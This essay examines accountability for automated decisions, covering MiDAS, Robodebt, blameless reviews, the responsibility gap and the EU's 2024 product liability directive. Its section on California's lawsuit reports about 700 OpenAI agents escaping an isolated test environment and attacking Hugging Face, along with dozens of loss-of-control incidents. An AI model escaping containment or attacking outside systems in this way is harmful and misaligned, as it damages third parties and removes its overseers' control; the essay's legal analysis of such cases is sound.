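If waiting is expensive, the agency can delay only the riskier decisions. Suppose it can identify 100 of the 1,000 decisions as riskier, and these include four of the five mistakes. Delaying those 100 saves 0.6 × 4 × £20,000 = £48,000, compared with £60,000 for delaying all 1,000. If each delay costs £30, the net saving is £45,000 for delaying the riskier decisions and £30,000 for delaying all of them. If each delay costs £10, the agency should delay them all.

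The 60% figure deserves the most suspicion, because a delay catches a mistake only if somebody who could spot it hears about it and can respond. MiDAS gave people 10 or 14 days to answer the questionnaire and another 30 to appeal, but a waiting period doesn't help someone whose letter went to an old address. In the federal case, Judge David Lawson pointed out that when a notice fails to arrive, the government is legally expected to take further reasonable steps to reach the person. Even notices that arrived might not have helped much, because the fraud notices didn't explain why the agency thought the claimant had lied.

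The calculation also adds up losses that fall on different people. A delay may cost the agency £10 and save a claimant £20,000, so an agency that counts only its own costs will delay too little.

### When waiting causes the harm

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A patient with a dangerous infection may die while a hospital double-checks a computer's warning, and a family with no food may go hungry if its payment comes a week late. If a one-day wait causes an unrecoverable loss of £8,000 in 1% of cases, it costs an average of £80 per decision, which is more than the £60 it saves in the example above.

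Paying someone benefits is often urgent, but collecting a debt from them rarely is. At an annual interest rate of 5%, waiting 30 days to collect £1,000 costs the government about £4. The governments that used MiDAS and Robodebt rushed to collect debts even though waiting would have cost them little.

When a decision can't wait, it is safer to take the step that is easier to reverse and check it afterwards. An agency unsure about a claim could pay for one week while it investigates. It may lose that week's money if the claim is false, but the amount is small and known in advance. A hospital has a harder choice because treatment can also do harm, so doctors have to weigh one irreversible risk against another.

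### Approval without attention

A person's approval adds protection only if the person can say no and sometimes does. An official who must approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has 144 seconds for each, even without breaks. If nearly all of them are correct, she will soon learn that clicking "approve" is almost always right. IT Brew also gives the example of a scheduling agent that asks "Are you sure?" before booking a meeting, which has the same weakness once people get used to the question.

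MiDAS's records show that an employee named beside a decision may have had little part in making it. The records listed who had moved each case from one stage to the next, with "batch" standing for the computer. An employee opened the files of another claimant, Hyon Pak, and "batch" closed them about four hours later. A member of staff nevertheless swore that she had decided his case herself, and another testified to seeing no evidence of an automatic decision. The agency later reversed the findings.

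An organisation can measure whether its approvers are paying attention by inserting some decisions it knows are wrong, with a safeguard to keep them from taking effect. If approvers stop 60 out of 100, the saving in the worked example is still £60 per decision. If they stop ten, it is £10, and the approval step may cost more than it saves. The test also needs cases in which the rule itself gives the wrong answer. Michigan's staff might have spotted departures from the decision trees well while approving every false fraud finding the trees produced.

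Approvers are more likely to notice a mistake if they review fewer cases and see the original evidence, such as the weekly wages, instead of the computer's conclusion. They also need permission to disagree. Before Michigan adopted MiDAS, some of its staff had been reluctant to accuse people of fraud, and the agency's contractor had treated that reluctance as a problem for the software to fix.

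## Who answers when the records are complete

Suppose the Australian agencies had kept perfect records and let the people affected read them. The job seeker whose payment stopped in 2023 could find out which program cancelled it, confirm that the program matched its source code and replay the cancellation. She could also see from the log that the program had relied on an outdated law. But she would still be without her payment, and the records would not oblige anyone to reply to her.

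### Why trust records more than people?

People often give unreliable accounts of their own decisions. An employee of Michigan's unemployment agency swore that she had decided a fraud case that the computer had closed. The Post Office denied for years that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts, and a complete log of Fujitsu's changes would have ended that dispute much sooner.

Even honest people may not know why they decided as they did. The Blog of the APA points out that a financial advisor may lend less often to people of colour because of an unconscious bias. If asked for reasons, such an advisor will answer sincerely but leave out the bias. Bias is easier to demonstrate in a program, because an investigator can submit the same application twice under different names and compare the results. This doesn't make programs fairer, and the blog warns that software often picks up its biases from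 past human decisions.

Records can also reduce the need for trust. A passenger at Felten's airport can repeat the calculation herself, so she does not have to believe a manager's explanation.

### Reviews that don't look for a culprit

Punishment can make the causes of a failure harder to find, because people who expect it tend to keep quiet. Google's engineers therefore hold blameless reviews, which the company described in its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. After a serious failure, they write down what happened, what damage it did, what caused it and what they will change. They assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had.

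In *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that an investigation should start with a human error, not end there. The investigator has to work out why the action made sense to the person at the time, because the next person in the same position will probably do the same thing.

At Knight Capital, for example, investigators looking for a culprit could have stopped at the technician who missed a server. In a blameless review, they would also ask why nobody checked the installation, why the new code reused an old flag and why staff didn't read the warning e-mails. Records suit this kind of review because they show what people could have known at each moment, without anyone having to confess.

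Blameless reviews still create obligations. Google's reviews give each follow-up task an owner, who must explain any delay. An employer can also be held responsible when individuals are not, as the SEC could charge Knight without anyone punishing the technician.

The method works best when everyone involved wants the same thing, as Google's engineers and managers do when they try to prevent outages. A job seeker who has lost four weeks' income isn't at the meeting. She may want an explanation, an apology or compensation, and the engineers can learn something useful without giving her any of these.

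### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and identified four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote with three others, applies those barriers to machine learning. The barriers are a good test of what complete records could achieve, because such records would weaken some of them much more than others.

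The first barrier is "many hands". *A Tech Blame Game*, from the New England Board of Higher Education, credits the phrase to the political scientist Dennis Thompson. Several teams write a program, which relies on other companies' software and runs on somebody else's hardware, so it may be hard to tell whose work caused the harm. Machine learning adds the people who define the problem, collect the data, choose a model and monitor it in use. Many developers also start with a model that another company trained, and that model had many makers of its own.

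Cooper and colleagues consider tracing a harm through all these stages a solvable technical problem. Complete records would largely solve it. But suppose the records show that a company released a general-purpose language model and a hospital used it to sort urgent cases, which the model did badly. They also show that the company hadn't warned against this use and the hospital hadn't tested the model for it. The company and the hospital can still disagree about whose job it was to prevent the harm, so somebody has to decide what each owed the patients.

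The second barrier is programmers' habit of treating bugs as nobody's fault because every large system has some. Someone may still be at fault for a particular bug, even if some bugs are unavoidable. Which bugs count as unavoidable also changes. When better tools for finding a type of mistake become available, leaving it in a program starts to look careless.

Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because a model's errors are often part of how it works. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every missed tumour as one of the expected 6%. Good test records would strengthen this excuse by confirming the 94%. But people chose to release the system at that accuracy, and they can explain why they thought it was good enough and what they arranged for the patients it would fail.

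The third barrier to accountability is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which played a part but had no intentions. Developers can also blame chance. Cooper and colleagues cite research in which changing the order of the training examples made a surprising difference to how well a model detected tumours. Recording the seed would make that order repeatable, but chance would still not be responsible for the result, because somebody chose one of the trained models and put it to use.

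Cooper and colleagues also dislike the phrase "accountable algorithms", which both Felten and Kroll's group used as a title, because it describes the algorithm itself as accountable. This is a fair criticism of the phrase but less fair to the proposals, which mostly give outsiders evidence about what officials did.

Records affect the fourth barrier, ownership without liability, the least. Software companies claim strong rights over their products but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for the damage those products do. They also refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy. Publishing everything would end the secrecy, but customers would still have agreed to the disclaimer.

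### Reasons that nobody owes

A log entry can give a reason for stopping a payment, such as "missed appointment; no reasonable excuse". Suppose the job seeker replies that she missed it because her landlord had changed the locks and her papers were inside. If the form has no field for this, the program can't consider it. According to the Blog of the APA, a computer can process only the kinds of data its designers prepared it to receive. An official can hear an unexpected fact, judge that it matters and change the decision.

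Someone also has to be able to change the policy. The Australian government could continue Robodebt after tribunals had rejected income averaging because no one with the power to stop the scheme had to respond to the tribunals' decisions.

A program cannot bear a penalty either. Masley is right that engineers can often improve a machine more reliably than punishment improves a person, but they need time and money to do this, and somebody else usually controls both. A penalty is useful mainly because it reaches the people who decide whether to pay for repairs, and deleting the program would do them little harm.

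### The responsibility gap

So far there has always been a person or organisation to question, even if it was hard to find. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that for some machines there may be nobody. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could know how it would behave and could control it.
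2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator meets this condition.
3. A machine that learns from experience changes its behaviour after it leaves the manufacturer, in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does, and the machine can't be responsible either.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up machines that learn or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill. Complete records don't fill this gap either, because his argument is about what people could have known beforehand. The records might show exactly how a machine learned to make a mistake, but only afterwards.

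The third step is less damaging than it looks, because people can often predict a system's failure rate without knowing which cases it will get wrong. The developers of the skin cancer system can't say which tumours it will miss, but they know it will miss some. Deciding to use it anyway, or to release a system whose error rate nobody has measured, is an ordinary human decision made with adequate knowledge and full control.

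People can also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, proposed that a sufficiently senior person could agree beforehand to answer for what a military robot does, even with no other causal link to its actions. Linux contributors make a similar but smaller commitment when they take full responsibility for code that an AI system wrote. Australian social security law assigns responsibility without requiring such agreement, by treating a computer program's decisions as the Secretary's.

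A person can agree in advance to be accountable for something nobody could have foreseen, even though signing a form doesn't seem to make them guilty of it. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires someone to explain, face judgement and possibly bear consequences. The arrangement is a sham, however, if the signer can neither switch the machine off nor refuse to use it.

### Blaming the nearest person

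The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in which a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the system's designers and its reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for which operators received much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel suggested it had closed. The indicator correctly showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators had no direct record of the valve's position.

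Another example is the 2009 crash of an Air France jet. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control. They made mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, then returned control to them when doing so was especially difficult.

Cooper and colleagues describe a commercial version, in which a company blames the user for misusing a product whose instructions or controls were unclear. They give Tesla's Autopilot as an example. In the Benavides case, the Miami jury divided the blame and held Tesla one-third responsible.

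Detailed logs can make this problem worse, because they usually name the last person to handle a case. The log of the Australian cancellation would name the official who recorded the missed appointment, not the lawyers and policy staff who dealt with the amendment. NEBHE observes that singling out one bad actor also preserves the comforting idea that reckless individuals cause disasters.

Before blaming the person named in a log, a reviewer should find out what that person could see, how much time they had and whether refusing would have changed anything. The Australian official could have recorded the failure differently but could not have made the program consider the claimant's circumstances.

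### Liability without a guilty individual

The law can specify in advance which organisation has to pay, so courts often don't need to find out which individual was to blame. The organisation can then settle matters with its staff and suppliers. An important new example is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

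Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. She does have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale, so a manufacturer can't escape liability merely because the product learned its dangerous behavior.

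Suppose an update to the software in a home heater makes it overheat and burn down a kitchen. The owner's case might go like this:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a fire report and the date of the update.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, which could include version histories, test results and logs. The court can require it to present them in an easily understandable form.
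3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the heater was defective. It does the same if the heater broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the fire if fires are typical of such defects.
5. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, the owner has to show only that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely.

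The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Even so, the owner should find it much easier to get the records she needs than Seema Misra or the victims in the Tesla case did.

The directive also addresses the problem of many hands. If a supplier's faulty component made the heater dangerous, the owner can claim the whole amount from either the supplier or the manufacturer, and the two companies can argue afterwards about who should bear the cost. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, from the company that stored and shipped the heater. If she can't identify any such company in the EU, a shop becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. Nobody can use a contract to exclude liability to her, which removes Nissenbaum's fourth barrier for the kinds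 of damage the directive covers.

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

This gives version histories and rollback some legal weight. A later, better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a manufacturer can publish a fix without conceding the case. But the court has to take a recall or other safety intervention into account, and withdrawing a dangerous update would probably count as one.

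### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover financial losses that occur without any of these kinds of damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear the losses from an AI agent.

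A European whose benefit payment stopped would therefore usually get nothing from the directive. She could claim if the episode caused a recognised psychological illness, but the directive covers only products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity, and an agency's own benefits software may not qualify.

*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to revive plans for separate AI liability rules. One Green member of the European Parliament remarked that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

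### Is documented compliance a defence?

Under the directive, a complete file of passed tests and signed approvals mostly won't protect a company from liability. The exemption for compliance applies only if the manufacturer proves that the defect was "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". This would cover a heater with a dangerous feature that the law required, but not one that met every safety rule and still caught fire.

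The file would still be useful as evidence. The court considers safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, and good test results could help rebut a presumption. But complying with all the relevant safety rules does not create a presumption that the product is safe, even though breaking one creates a presumption that it is defective.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. For software that the manufacturer still controls, the relevant time can continue after the sale. The standard is objective, so records showing that the company's own tests found nothing aren't enough. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide to how countries are implementing the directive.

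Records of careful work matter more under negligence law, where liability depends on whether someone took reasonable care. In a law review article, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence law for the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build AI systems. One advantage is that the court has to examine what the developer did and why, whereas strict liability can compensate a victim without anyone explaining anything. Cooper and colleagues similarly distinguish a liable party, who compensates the victim, from an accountable one, who steps forward to answer for the harm. They nevertheless favour strict liability for many harms, because otherwise victims bear the loss whenever blame is hard to trace.

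A negligence standard may also discourage companies from keeping records. *We should push for no fault liability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company may avoid investigating its models' risks if a report could later show that it knew of a risk and went ahead anyway. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it knew, so it has less reason to avoid finding out.

The directive reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A company that hides a damaging test report risks a presumption of defect, but one that never ran the test has nothing to disclose, because the duty covers only evidence it holds. The claimant would then have to rely on another presumption, such as the one for excessive difficulty. Blameless reviews could also become less candid if engineers expect a claimant's lawyer to read them. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries don't protect even communications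 with in-house lawyers from disclosure.

### How far the directive has become law

A directive generally gives people no claim against a private company until their country has turned it into national law. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so by late summer 2026. Twelve countries had prepared draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

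Germany was among the countries furthest along. Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that the country's new law would cover apps and AI systems from the 9th. The Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. An Austrian injured by a new app that month may have to rely on the old law.

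A correction in May also changed the starting date. The original text applied to products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, which left out that day itself, so the correction changed this to after 8 December. The date matters because the 1985 rules will still govern products already on the market by then.

### California's case against OpenAI

An American lawsuit may test how far a company must answer for AI agents that nobody told to do harm. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

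The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards for testing, used a flawed environment and missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of its part only when Hugging Face contacted it, nearly a week after the breach according to reporting cited in Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026).

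Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither claim depends on finding a guilty engineer or showing that an agent intended anything. Both concern the company's own conduct, namely how it tested its models and what it told the public. A victory would therefore not establish that even a careful company must answer for everything its agents do. The LessWrong post argues that the law should go that far and treat the attack as if OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face.

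Much of the dispute between California and OpenAI is about records. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

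These positions are compatible because a company can publish a lot about one incident and still withhold what an investigator asks for about others. OpenAI chose what to put in its own reports, but a court can decide what it must hand over.

Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The orders may matter more than the money. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. Counting every person the company allegedly misled would give a far larger sum.

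No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations. Another November suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), uses the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The four campaign groups behind it cite incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police.

### Who should do what about the stopped payment

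The Australian job seeker needs good records and people who must act on them. The table shows one way to divide the five tasks.

| Task | What the records supply | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what acted | The ID and hash of the installed program, and a build that matches its source code | An outside auditor who holds earlier hashes |
| Establish what it did | A tamper-evident log of the cancellation | Services Australia, which must let the job seeker see and dispute the entry |
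| Judge whether it was right | The wording of the law that the program relied on | An official who can restore the payment, then a tribunal; the Ombudsman for faults that affect many people |
| Identify who answers | The name of the person in charge of the policy and its software | DEWR's Secretary |
| Put things right | A list of everyone affected | Services Australia for missed payments; DEWR for compensation and an apology |

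Records are enough for nearly all of the first task and much of the second. They fall short on the second because the job seeker may be the only person who knows that the recorded reason for missing the appointment is false. She needs a way to say so before the payment stops, and someone at Services Australia who is required to look at her evidence.

The third task needs people with different powers. An official can restore one payment quickly, and a tribunal can overrule the official, but neither would necessarily stop the program from cancelling the next person's payment. An ombudsman can investigate the pattern but can only recommend a remedy. The Secretary should therefore have to respond in public, within a fixed time, to any finding that the software has applied the law wrongly.

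The law already makes the Secretary answerable for the program's decisions, and that should not depend on whether the Secretary knew about the fault. But a department head can't compare every rule in the software with every amendment. One named senior official should have that job, with access to lawyers and programmers and the power to switch off automatic cancellations. Without that power, the official would be what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little control over. The person who recorded the missed appointment should have to explain only that entry.

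For the last task, the agencies should use their list to find people and pay them without waiting for each one to complain. The job seeker should get back the money for the four weeks, with a letter saying the cancellation was unlawful. If she also lost a tenancy because of the delay, the payment system's logs won't record it, so DEWR needs someone who can hear her account and decide what it owes her.
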